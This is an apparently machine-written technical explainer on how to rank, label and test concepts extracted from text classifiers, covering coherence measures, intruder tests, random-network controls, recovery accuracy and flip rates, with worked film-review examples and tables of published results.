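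A linear head also makes the Sobol calculation unnecessary for a single text, because each total index is (uᵢcᵢ)² divided by the sum of all such squares. This ranks the concepts in the same order as the absolute value of gradient times input. The same may apply to COCKATIEL's RoBERTa classifiers. Jourdan and colleagues added the ReLU after the first of the head's two layers, and if only the final linear layer comes after it, the concepts can't interact in the logit. Hundreds of masked runs would then rank the concepts in the same order as one gradient calculation, but wouldn't show whether each concept raises or lowers the logit.

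If the head isn't linear, the gradient describes only small changes around the current text. Suppose a standard S-shaped function converts the five-excerpt classifier's output into a probability. "The acting is superb" (E2) has an output of 4, which becomes a probability of 0.98. The curve is nearly flat there, so gradient times input for acting is only 0.11. Removing acting lowers the output to −2 and the probability to 0.12, a fall of 0.86. Gradient times input therefore works better on the output before the conversion. If the head has several layers, masking is safer because it covers the whole range from absent to fully present.

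### From one text to a whole class

A ranking for a class has to combine values from many texts, and a simple average can understate a concept's influence because positive and negative values cancel. Across the five excerpts, the SVD concept that contrasts acting with humour contributes 1.5, 3, −1.5, −3 and 0. These values average zero, although the concept changes the output for four of the five excerpts. The average of their absolute values is 1.8.

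A concept that matters a little in every review can get the same average importance as one that decides the classifier's prediction for a few reviews. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore report how often each concept is the most important one, and how accurate the classifier is on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Where the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. A ranking by average importance would place this second concept far down the list, although somebody looking for errors would want to know about it.

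### Showing a concept to readers

The usual way to describe a concept is to list its highest-scoring excerpts. For the acting concept, the list would start with "The acting is superb", followed by "The lead is convincing" and "A decent cast and decent jokes".

Readers may also want to know which words in an excerpt produced the score. COCKATIEL finds them by occlusion, which means hiding one part of the input and measuring what changes. The influence of word j in sentence i on concept k is

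φ(k, i, j) = Uᵢᵏ − Ũᵢ₋ⱼᵏ

The first term is the sentence's score for the concept, and the second is its score after the program replaces the word with a zero. If "The acting is superb" scores 2 for acting and 0.5 without "superb", the word's influence is 1.5. The program can also hide whole clauses. Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion partly because Fel, Cadène and colleagues had found that, on text classifiers, it was more faithful than several gradient methods and their own Sobol method. But that comparison was about the effect of words on predictions, which might differ from their effect on concept scores.

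The display gives each word the colour of the concept it influences most, with darker shades for more influence. This requires comparing scores between concepts, but NMF leaves their scales arbitrary, so rescaling a concept vector could change the colour of some words without any change in the classifier. Giving all the concept vectors the same length first would at least make the rule consistent. Occlusion also understates the influence of words that repeat the same idea. In "a superb, magnificent lead", hiding either adjective leaves the other, so both may be shaded only lightly.

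In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues describe each concept with single words, without excerpts. They score the words that are frequent enough in the dataset and show the five with the highest scores. For methods that permit negative scores, they also show the five with the lowest. In a concept such as the SVD contrast, the top words would be about acting and the bottom ones about humour. Showing both is essential there, because a reader who saw only the top five would not learn that jokes lower the score.

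The shortest description is a written label. Jourdan and colleagues chose theirs by hand after looking at the important words and clauses. A language model can do the same from the top examples, and *Interpreto*, by Poché and colleagues, supports this along with top words and excerpts. *ConSim* has another procedure, in which a language model proposes a list of labels and writes sentences to represent each one. A concept then gets the label whose sentences have the highest average score. This avoids a separate request for every concept, but it always returns a label. If the list contains only opinions about films, the concept behind "we saw it on a rainy Tuesday" will get the name of an opinion. (A later section compares top words with such labels as aids to predicting a classifier's output.)

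### How the descriptions mislead

The highest-scoring excerpts can be unusual in ways that have little to do with the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring questions in a dataset for each of BERT's 768 neurons. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of the lists. The 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places. Someone reading several lists could easily find a theme in the same few odd questions each time. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the misleading patterns.

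The top excerpts can also show only one of the patterns that raise a concept's score. *Circuit Insights* (2025) says that a description largely depends on which pattern dominates the top examples, and that it often omits the others. Suppose a film-review concept responds strongly to praise for actors and moderately to praise for directors, and the dataset contains thousands of comments on actors. The top 20 excerpts may then all be about actors, and the label will be "praise for the acting", even though most reviews with a moderate score could be about directors.

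A different dataset may suggest an entirely different meaning, as happened with the BERT neuron that at first seemed to detect questions about song meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to each dataset occupying its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region for each dataset, and they resemble their neighbours there.

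They also checked whether any trends held in all the datasets. For each neuron, they divided the sentences of a dataset into five equal groups by score and counted common words in each group. In any one dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. This is still more than chance would produce across all four datasets, so some directions do have a stable meaning, but most trends that look convincing in one dataset are absent from at least one other.

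The name also depends on who chooses it. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own labels, and suggest topic models (programs that find themes from word counts) to make naming more objective. The annotators in the BERT study differed a lot in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences and another recorded 40 in 25, though they didn't all look at the same sets. It helps to have two people name each concept separately, without telling them how important it is or which class it favours. If one writes "praise for the acting" and the other writes "strong adjectives", the excerpts aren't enough to choose between the names.

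### Checking a label

Several recent studies of language models use weaker examples as well as the top ones. *DECODE* (2026) divides the examples that activate a direction into four groups by strength and takes five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero scores. A researcher can do the same with excerpts from a classifier's data, and should show each excerpt's score beside it.

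How the range is divided matters because high scores are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 excerpts have scores between 0 and 10, and 900 of them score below 2. If they are split into four groups of 250, every excerpt in the three lowest groups scores below 2, as do 150 in the highest group, so the reader would see hardly anything from the middle of the range. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead builds its label tests from four bands of equal width, which here would be 0 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, and so on. Bands of equal width show how the meaning changes with the score, while groups of equal size give a better idea of a typical excerpt.

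A label should also work on texts that its author hasn't seen. In a detection test, a person or a language model receives only the label and a new excerpt, and judges whether the concept is active in it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing the labels. One language model writes each label and a different one tests it, on up to 50 active and 50 inactive examples.

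Random inactive examples make the test too easy. "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday" fits neither "praise for the acting" nor "strong adjectives", so it doesn't help us tell which label is better. The same study therefore also includes as many as 50 inactive examples in which a similar direction is active. For the acting concept, a suitable excerpt would be "the scenery is superb", which fits only "strong adjectives".

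A single detection score isn't very reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested labels for directions in two language models with four kinds of test, and detection was the most stable. In one of the models, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the scores of individual labels changed a lot when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection. Lasting differences between the directions accounted for only 18% of the variation in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best labels on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the labels affected the scores much less than drawing new examples did.

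Anyone who publishes a label should test it on several fresh draws of excerpts and report the spread of its scores as well as the average. Ranking the concepts first keeps this work manageable. If three concepts account for most of the importance in a class, as in COCKATIEL's RoBERTa classifier, a researcher can concentrate on testing those three labels.

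## Testing whether a concept looks coherent to readers

A concept's label can be accurate only if its excerpts have something in common. To test this, researchers compare the concept with passages that people have marked, calculate how similar its excerpts or top words are, ask people to find an excerpt that doesn't belong, or collect ratings from people or language models. These tests help filter out concepts that readers can't make sense of, but none examines how the classifier reaches its predictions.

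### Agreement with people's annotations

The beer reviews that Jourdan and colleagues used to compare 10 with 20 concepts also allow a comparison with other methods. People had marked the passages about four aspects, including taste, in 994 reviews. The classifier had learned only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, without access to these marks. Precision is the share of a concept's selected words that people had marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the concept selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives averages over the four aspects, out of 100, alongside those for ConRAT, the self-explaining classifier described earlier.

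| Method and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL, l = 20 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT, l = 20 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| COCKATIEL, l = 10 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 45.5 |
| ConRAT, l = 10 | 38.2 | 17.6 | 23.8 |

The letter l has a different meaning for each method, which complicates COCKATIEL's apparent lead of 6 points in one setting and almost 22 in the other. For COCKATIEL, l is the number of concepts. The ConRAT figures match those published by Antognini and Faltings, who used l for the length of an excerpt in words and kept five concepts in both settings. Reducing l from 20 to 10 therefore halves the text that ConRAT can select for an aspect, and its recall falls by more than half. The same change gives COCKATIEL fewer concepts to choose from, but each can still cover as much text as before.

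The larger gap mostly results from this mismatch. ConRAT's precision and recall for taste imply that people marked about 35 words per review for that aspect. A ten-word excerpt can cover at most 29% of them, so even a perfect one would have an F1 of about 45. ConRAT therefore could not have matched COCKATIEL's F1 of 50.9 for taste.

The 20-word comparison is fairer, but COCKATIEL leads there because it selects more text, and its precision is slightly lower. The two methods also explain different classifiers (RoBERTa and a recurrent network), so we can't attribute the gap to the explanations alone. The annotations suit COCKATIEL because they mark whole sentences, and it formed its beer concepts from sentences.

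Jourdan and colleagues picked the best-matching concept for each aspect on the same annotated reviews they used for the final scores. Antognini and Faltings matched their five concepts to the aspects by hand. A cleaner test would choose the concepts on half the reviews and score them on the other half. It would also run the same search over 20 random directions, since the best of 20 candidates may match an aspect fairly well by luck.

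Jourdan and colleagues point out that the search ignored how important each concept was to the classifier. The concept that best matches taste might have no effect on the predicted rating. They present the test only as an automatic check that COCKATIEL can produce understandable concepts, and the test is reasonable evidence of that.

### Similarity of excerpts and top words

Few datasets have such annotations, so researchers often calculate the similarity of a concept's texts instead. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* introduces a measure called ConceptSim. For concept j, the program first divides the test texts into an active and an inactive group according to their concept scores. It then converts each active text s into a vector e(s) with Sentence-BERT, a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and computes

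ConceptSim(j) = average over all pairs s, s′ of [ e(s) · e(s′) / (|e(s)| |e(s′)|) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if three active texts have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, ConceptSim is 0.5.

Texts in some datasets are more alike than in others, so the published scores are standardised using the mean and variance of pairwise similarity in each dataset. ClassifSAE's average scores were between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the language model, which means that pairs of texts sharing a concept were on average less than half a standard deviation more similar than an ordinary pair. ConceptSHAP scored between 0.19 and 0.39. HI-Concept scored between 0.06 and 0.20, although its concepts generally had more effect on predictions.

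Part of ClassifSAE's lead may come from how often its concepts are active. ICA's concepts were active on every text, so its score was bound to be close to zero. ClassifSAE's concepts were active on about 10% of texts and ConceptSHAP's on 23% to 38%, and the texts in a narrower selection are usually more alike. Comparing every method on the 10% of texts where each concept is most active would be fairer.

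Some evidence suggests that similarity scores correlate with readers' judgments. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to rate the readability of 200 concepts from a small language model on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling them which method had produced each concept. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the average cosine similarity of the words that activated a concept, and 0.80 with that of the words the model became more likely to produce when the concept was active. Li and colleagues recommend the measure as an inexpensive substitute for human ratings when there are many concepts, but still want people involved in more rigorous studies.

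However, they compared individual words, whereas ConceptSim compares whole texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured the similarity of short passages and found that it had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ability to spot a passage that didn't belong. They suspect that their small embedding network gave too much weight to the surrounding words. Long film reviews could cause a similar problem for ConceptSim, because two reviews that both praise the jokes may have little else in common.

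Topic coherence uses only a concept's top words. A common version, C_V, slides a window of typically 110 words through a collection of texts and measures how much more often each pair of top words appears together than chance would predict. This gives each word a list of numbers describing its association with all the top words. The C_V score is the average cosine similarity between each word's list and a single list that combines them all.

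Automatic coherence scores may not agree with readers' judgements. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared programs that find topics in text and found that the scores favoured one program over others where human judgements did not. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, collected almost 4,000 judgements on topics from philosophy of science journals and found that coherence scores didn't always match people's ability to find an intruding word. Li and colleagues dropped two simpler co-occurrence measures because the scores varied too much between samples of text.

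Coherent concepts can also duplicate one another, so Prouteau and colleagues added a test of distinctness, in which annotators saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. The same test would show whether readers can tell "praise for the acting" from "praise for the cast".

### Intruders and ratings

In Paulo and Belrose's version of the intruder test, a person sees five passages, each with some words highlighted, and has to find the one that doesn't activate the direction being tested. The other four come from the same tenth of the direction's range of scores, and the intruder comes from passages that activate other directions. The test needs no label, so a badly written label can't lower the score.

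Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 directions from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With passages from the highest-scoring tenth, they succeeded 78% of the time, so showing only the top excerpts will tend to make a concept look more coherent than it is. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 was a good stand-in for them, since its success rates across the 56 directions correlated with theirs at 0.84.

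A language model also judged sets of five passages that all activated the same direction, but one to a different degree. It identified this intruder 51% of the time when the intruder had the lowest score and the other four had the highest. Weak and strong examples of the same direction can therefore differ noticeably in content.

Ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' raters mostly gave scores between 2 and 4, so the ratings differed less between methods than the automatic measures did. Antognini and Faltings gave crowdworkers a harder task. The workers saw only the words a method had selected from a beer review, and had to identify which aspect of the beer they described and whether the opinion was favourable. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. ConRAT had the highest success rate of the five methods compared.

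### ECO-Concept's coherence scores

Sun and colleagues used several of these tests to compare ECO-Concept with COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP and ProtoTEx, a self-explaining classifier that compares texts with learned examples. Each method produced 20 concepts for each of seven datasets. "Semantics" is the share of concepts with a clear meaning, and "distinctiveness" is the share that a language model judged unique. "Consistency" is the topic coherence of the ten most activated words. In the intruder test, people had to find the odd one out of four examples. The table averages the published results over the seven datasets.

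| Method | Semantics | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 81% |
| COCKATIEL | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 73% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 59% |
| ProtoTEx | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 57% |

ECO-Concept has the best average on every measure, but its high semantics score is partly a result of its training, which suppressed concepts in which GPT-4o found no meaning. The semantics score is based on a similar judgement. The intruder test is better evidence because people took it. ECO-Concept came first in that test on all seven datasets, but each figure is based on only about 60 answers, and its lead over COCKATIEL on tweets is a single answer.

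The measures sometimes disagree. On IMDB film reviews, only 35% of COCKATIEL's concepts had a clear meaning by the semantics measure, yet people found the intruder among its examples 83% of the time. Excerpts can seem alike to people even when a language model can't summarise what they share. ConceptSHAP had the highest semantics score on tweets (0.80) but a distinctiveness of only 0.30, so many of its readable concepts were duplicates.

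On hotel reviews, COCKATIEL's consistency was slightly higher than ECO-Concept's, at 0.49 against 0.48. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because COCKATIEL extracts its concepts from shorter sentences. If they are right, splitting texts into shorter excerpts could raise a coherence score without changing the classifier. A fair comparison should therefore give every method excerpts of similar length.

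Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate the concepts for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, and ECO-Concept again came first on every dataset. But the raters saw a written summary beside each concept's top three examples. A fluent summary could make loosely related examples seem more alike, so it would be safer to collect the ratings before showing the summary.

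### Coherence that doesn't come from the classifier

Once a method has grouped excerpts by their activations, ConceptSim, C_V and intruder tests don't use the classifier head. In the first film-review classifier, changing the head's weight for viewing circumstances from 0 to 5 would make "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday" strong evidence that a review is favourable. The concept's excerpts and coherence scores would stay the same, although methods that use predictions during grouping might form different groups. The concept accuracy that Bouchacourt and Denoyer reported for EDUCE has the same limitation, since it depends only on how well one can tell the excerpts apart.

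Some coherence comes from the data. Film reviews often discuss acting, plots, jokes and trips to the cinema, and each subject has its own vocabulary. A method that did little more than group excerpts that share words would produce many readable concepts, whatever the classifier had learned.

A coherence score computed with an outside encoder depends on how that encoder measures similarity. Sentence-BERT may place "the acting is superb" close to "the acting is dreadful" because both are about acting, although a film-review classifier has to separate them. A group of varied compliments may also score low even though the classifier treats them alike.

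Li and colleagues measured the relationship between readability and faithfulness. They changed or removed each concept inside a language model and compared the effect on the model's output with the concept's readability score. The correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.3. They tested one small language model, so the exact figures may not apply to classifiers, but correlations this low give little reason to assume that readable concepts are influential.

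### Control experiments

A coherence score is easier to interpret when compared with the score for a control that should not look coherent. Random directions are the easiest control to produce. As described earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns about as often for random directions as for BERT's neurons. The patterns were also about equally strong. On average, 6.8 of the ten sentences fitted the pattern for a neuron and 6.9 for a random direction, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

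Another control leaves the network unchanged but makes the extraction partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, either fixed some parts of an autoencoder at random values or kept its concept vectors close to random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, so readable results are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

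Running the same extraction on an untrained network can show how much of the concepts' apparent coherence comes from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained language models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They extracted directions from both, had a language model describe each direction, and tested whether the description could be used to identify the words that activated it. The gap between trained and random networks was clear in small models but narrow in larger ones.

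A random network still gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, so texts that share words get related activations. In *No Training Required* (2019), a simple classifier reached up to 71.8% accuracy on film-review sentences using sentence vectors built from random word vectors. When Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

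Directions from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while directions from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Counting the different words behind a concept is therefore useful. A group whose excerpts all contain "superb" could come from an untrained network, but a group that also includes "her best performance in years" is less likely to.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in a network's raw activation numbers, and its control separates trained networks from random ones much better. Average scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained language models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for randomly initialised versions. In two of the random networks, none of the 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third only 11 did. One possible reason is that an autoencoder adjusts its directions to fit any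 structure in its input, including shared words, while the raw numbers are fixed in advance. Each extraction method therefore needs its own control.

For a classifier, a more specific control is to train a second network on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test, which compares the second network's explanations with those of a network trained on the real labels. If an explanation method gives the same result for both, it can't be explaining what the network learned about the relationship between inputs and labels. In the experiments on images of digits, some heatmaps from the shuffled-label network still highlighted the digit and could have been mistaken for legitimate explanations.

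Nobody seems to have published either the untrained-network or the shuffled-label control for concepts extracted from a text classifier. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained network on real labels and another on shuffled labels, then extract concepts from both with the same excerpts, method and number of concepts. Learning shuffled labels requires memorising texts, which could damage the network's representation of language, so the comparison should also include the pretrained network before fine-tuning and a network whose weights are all random.

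Suppose standardised ConceptSim is 0.45 with real labels, 0.40 in the pretrained network and 0.15 in the random one. About a third of the coherence is then present without any training, pretraining accounts for most of the rest, and learning the task adds only 0.05. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether a difference that small is reliable. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the head uses a particular concept.

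### Using coherence sensibly

Coherence still matters because a concept can affect predictions without helping readers understand them. Suppose removing a concept changes 12% of predictions, but its top excerpts are as unrelated as "the plot drags" and "my brother lent me the disc". Readers would know that the classifier relies on something, but they couldn't judge whether it should or predict which reviews the concept will affect.

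Poor coherence can also point to a fault in the extraction. Two ideas may have merged into one concept because the excerpts were too long or there were too few concepts, and a second run with shorter excerpts or more concepts might separate them. Alternatively, the classifier may respond to something readers overlook, such as punctuation or sentence length, which a researcher can check by comparing these properties in high- and low-scoring excerpts.

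If an important concept remains unreadable, the explanation should still include it, marked as unexplained, with its share of the total importance. If the readable concepts account for only 40% of the total importance, an explanation that showed only those concepts would look convincing but leave out most of what drives the predictions.

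## Testing concepts by rebuilding and removing them inside the model

Coherence scores don't depend on the weights of the classifier head, so testing whether the classifier uses a concept requires running the head. A researcher can replace a text's activation with the version rebuilt from its concept scores and check whether the prediction stays the same. The researcher can also remove one concept from the rebuilt activation and check whether the prediction changes.

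### Rebuilding the activation

Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose prediction stays the same after rebuilding. In the five-excerpt example, the vectors for acting and humour rebuild every activation exactly, so recovery accuracy is 100%. The single vector (1, 1, 1) changes two predictions, so recovery accuracy falls to 60%, while the acting vector alone changes none despite a larger squared error. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* prefers recovery accuracy to squared error because a rebuild with a smaller squared error can still change more predictions.

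High recovery accuracy is often easy to get near the end of a network. If the head is linear and there are two categories, every prediction depends on a single direction, given by the head's weights. In the example this direction is (1, −0.5, 1), and one concept along it would preserve all five predictions, though it would mean nothing more specific than "favourable". When *Unveiling Decision-Making* extracted concepts from each layer of a news classifier, recovery accuracy declined steadily towards the earlier layers, so figures from different layers aren't comparable.

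A related measure is completeness, the training goal of ConceptSHAP. Under the definition in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one searches for the best possible mapping from concept scores to activations, runs the head on the result, and computes

(accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

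A score of 1 means that the concept scores are enough to match the classifier's accuracy. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a low score as a sign that an important concept is missing. TCAV can't detect missing concepts because it only measures whether a given concept is related to the prediction.

But the search for a mapping makes completeness weak evidence that the classifier uses any particular concept. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for a single yes-or-no concept and two categories, the share of predictions one can recover is

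½ + ½ × (p₁ |m₁| + p₀ |m₀|)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of texts with and without the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the average predictions in those two groups, counting favourable as +1 and unfavourable as −1. Humour is present in E3, E4 and E5, where the average prediction is −1/3, and absent in E1 and E2, where it is 1. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1) = 0.8. Someone who knew only whether an excerpt mentions humour could therefore get four of the five predictions right, although humour has no effect on the head. The formula depends only on how often the concept and each prediction occur together. Without a learned mapping, rebuilding the activations from the humour vector alone gives an output of −2 for every excerpt and recovers only two predictions.

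ConceptSHAP's importance scores have the same weakness. They are Shapley values, which average how much a concept adds to completeness over every order of adding the concepts. If we simplify completeness to the share of predictions recovered, the best constant guess scores 0.6, humour alone scores 0.8, and acting scores 1 with or without humour. Humour adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.1, while acting averages 0.3. Humour therefore receives a quarter of the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it.

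### Removing one concept

To measure a flip rate, the researcher sets one concept's score to zero, rebuilds the activation, runs the head on it, and counts how many predictions differ from those made with all the concepts in place.

| Excerpt | All concepts | Without acting | Without humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 "The lead is convincing" | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| E2 "The acting is superb" | 4 | −2 | 4 |
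| E3 "It has some good jokes" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| E4 "I laughed all the way through" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| E5 "A decent cast and decent jokes" | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Removing the acting concept flips three of the five predictions, a flip rate of 60%. Removing the humour concept flips none and leaves every output unchanged. The classifier therefore doesn't use humour, even though the concept is coherent and part of a perfect rebuilding.

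A flip rate misses changes that are too small to alter the category, but total variation distance picks them up. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. With the S-shaped function used earlier to turn outputs into probabilities, the average distance over the five excerpts is 0.42 for acting and 0 for humour. Some researchers report the change in accuracy instead, but this can hide a concept's influence, because accuracy stays the same if removing the concept corrects one mistake and causes another.

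These comparisons start from the rebuilt activation, so they are hard to interpret when recovery accuracy is low. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023), the paper on HI-Concept, gives an example. Dropping the training term that preserves predictions lowered recovery accuracy from 99.9% to 68%, yet the average accuracy change from removing concepts rose from 10.5% to 17.4%. The paper warns against trusting the larger effect, since the rebuilt activations no longer reproduce the classifier's decisions.

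The flip rate also depends on which texts go into the average. If a concept is active in 5% of texts and removing it flips 40% of those, the conditional flip rate is 40%, but the global rate, over all texts, is 2%. The global rate shows how much the classifier relies on the concept overall, while the conditional rate is the one to use when investigating a decision about a text that contains it. Conditional rates can be imprecise for rare concepts. In a test set of 2,000 tweets, 100 would contain this concept, so the 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Conditional rates also depend on the cut-off for calling a concept active.

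### Removing concepts in order

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking of concepts. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the output after each removal. For an insertion curve, the researcher sets all concept scores to zero, then restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

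The three excerpts labelled favourable (E1, E2 and E5) have an average output of 2. Removing the acting concept first lowers the average to −2, and removing humour as well doesn't change it. Removing humour first leaves the average at 2, and it falls only when acting is removed too.

Jourdan and colleagues drew both curves for COCKATIEL's concepts in a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB film reviews. They ordered the concepts by Sobol index, in the reverse of that order, and at random, and averaged the results over ten sets of 10,000 reviews. On both curves, the Sobol order did better than the random order and much better than the reverse. The ten sets must overlap because the IMDB collection has only 50,000 reviews, but with that many reviews, sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

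The comparison is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful. It is weaker evidence about the concepts themselves, because all three orders used the same concepts. Twenty random directions, ranked by their effect on the output, would also do better in that order than in reverse. It would be useful to run the entire procedure on random directions and compare the curves with COCKATIEL's.

Ranking concepts by Sobol index doesn't always give the best order for a deletion curve, because Sobol indices ignore the direction of an effect. A concept that counts strongly against a class may come early in the order, and removing it makes the curve rise.

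Bhusal and colleagues used similar curves to compare different sets of concepts. They plotted accuracy and scored the area above the deletion curve, so higher is better. For one image network on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.89 for deletion and 0.97 for insertion, while CRAFT scored 0.75 and 0.93. These scores favour methods that concentrate the evidence in a few concepts. A single concept along the head's weights would score best, since removing it would remove all the evidence at once, but readers would learn only that the classifier rates favourable reviews as favourable.

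### The ClassifSAE benchmark

*Unveiling Decision-Making* compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each adapted to four tasks (AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets). Each method extracted 20 concepts. The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over the four datasets. The flip rates are conditional, and ConceptSim is the standardised similarity of the texts that share a concept.

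| Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim | Texts where a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.52% | 2.48% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.50% | 6.63% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 99.33% | 29.66% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 97.39% | 2.04% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.75% | 9.86% | 0.45 | 10% |

All five methods preserve at least 96% of the predictions, but their flip rates range from 2% to 30%. ICA has the highest recovery accuracy and almost the lowest flip rate, so recovery accuracy can't replace a removal test. HI-Concept's concepts have the largest effects, and ClassifSAE's are the most coherent. *Unveiling Decision-Making* concludes that current methods don't fully reconcile the two aims.

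If removing a concept changes nothing where it is inactive, multiplying the conditional flip rate by the last column gives a rough global rate of about 12% for HI-Concept, 2.5% for ICA and 0.9% for ClassifSAE. Removing an average ICA concept therefore changes more of BERT's predictions overall than removing an average ClassifSAE concept, although the latter changes a larger share of predictions on the texts that contain the concept.

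The ranking of the methods also changes between models. Averaged over all seven models, the flip rate is about 21% for HI-Concept, 13% for ClassifSAE, 7% for the ordinary autoencoder and 3% for the other two. But on the Llama model, ClassifSAE reached 17.6%, the ordinary autoencoder 16.0% and HI-Concept only 7.3%. On IMDB, HI-Concept's flip rate was 59.3% for one model and 0.5% for another. All the results come from a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of this variation would disappear on a second run.

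### What a low flip rate means

A low flip rate can mean that the classifier doesn't use a concept, or that many concepts contribute and no single one decides the prediction. ConceptSHAP's results on IMDB show the second case. For three of the seven models, removing one concept flipped 0.00% of predictions, while recovery accuracy was above 99%. Removing all 20 concepts would set every score to zero, so all reviews would have the same rebuilt activation and get the same prediction. About half the predictions would change, because the collection has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. That couldn't happen if all the concepts were unused, so some of them must matter jointly.

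This can happen through simple addition. Suppose ten concepts each add 0.5 to the output of a head that starts from −2. The output is 3, and removing any one concept lowers it to 2.5. The prediction flips only after six are gone. Removing one of these concepts changes the output by 0.5, while removing humour doesn't change it at all, so comparing outputs instead of predicted categories is enough to tell the two cases apart.

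When either of two concepts is enough to produce the classifier's output, removing just one leaves the output unchanged, so the effect shows up only when both are removed together.

*Unveiling Decision-Making* tested joint removal with one language model on AG News. It assigned each concept to the category where its average score was highest, then removed the top 25%, 50%, 70% and finally all of a category's concepts. Removing concepts individually gave a flip rate of 2.9% for the ordinary autoencoder and 22.1% for ClassifSAE. Removing a small part of a category's group also did less damage with the ordinary autoencoder, but removing the whole group caused about the same average loss of accuracy for both methods. The paper's explanation is that the ordinary autoencoder's concepts for one category tend to be active together with similar strengths, so the others make up for one that is removed.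 That seems right, and it means many of those concepts are closer to duplicates than to unused ones. A control that removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts would show how much of the damage comes from removing so much at once.

Very high flip rates also deserve some suspicion. On AG News with the DeBERTa model, HI-Concept's average was 81%. About five of its 20 concepts were active in a typical story, so removing any one of them would change the story's predicted category about four times out of five. A news story usually contains plenty of evidence for its category, so the original classifier is unlikely to depend that heavily on each piece. More likely, the network that rebuilds activations from HI-Concept's scores produces abnormal activations when one of the scores is missing.

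### What to put in a concept's place

Setting a score to zero is one way to remove a concept. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for part of a network. Alternatives include replacing the score with its average value, its value from another text, or a constant chosen to do the least harm.

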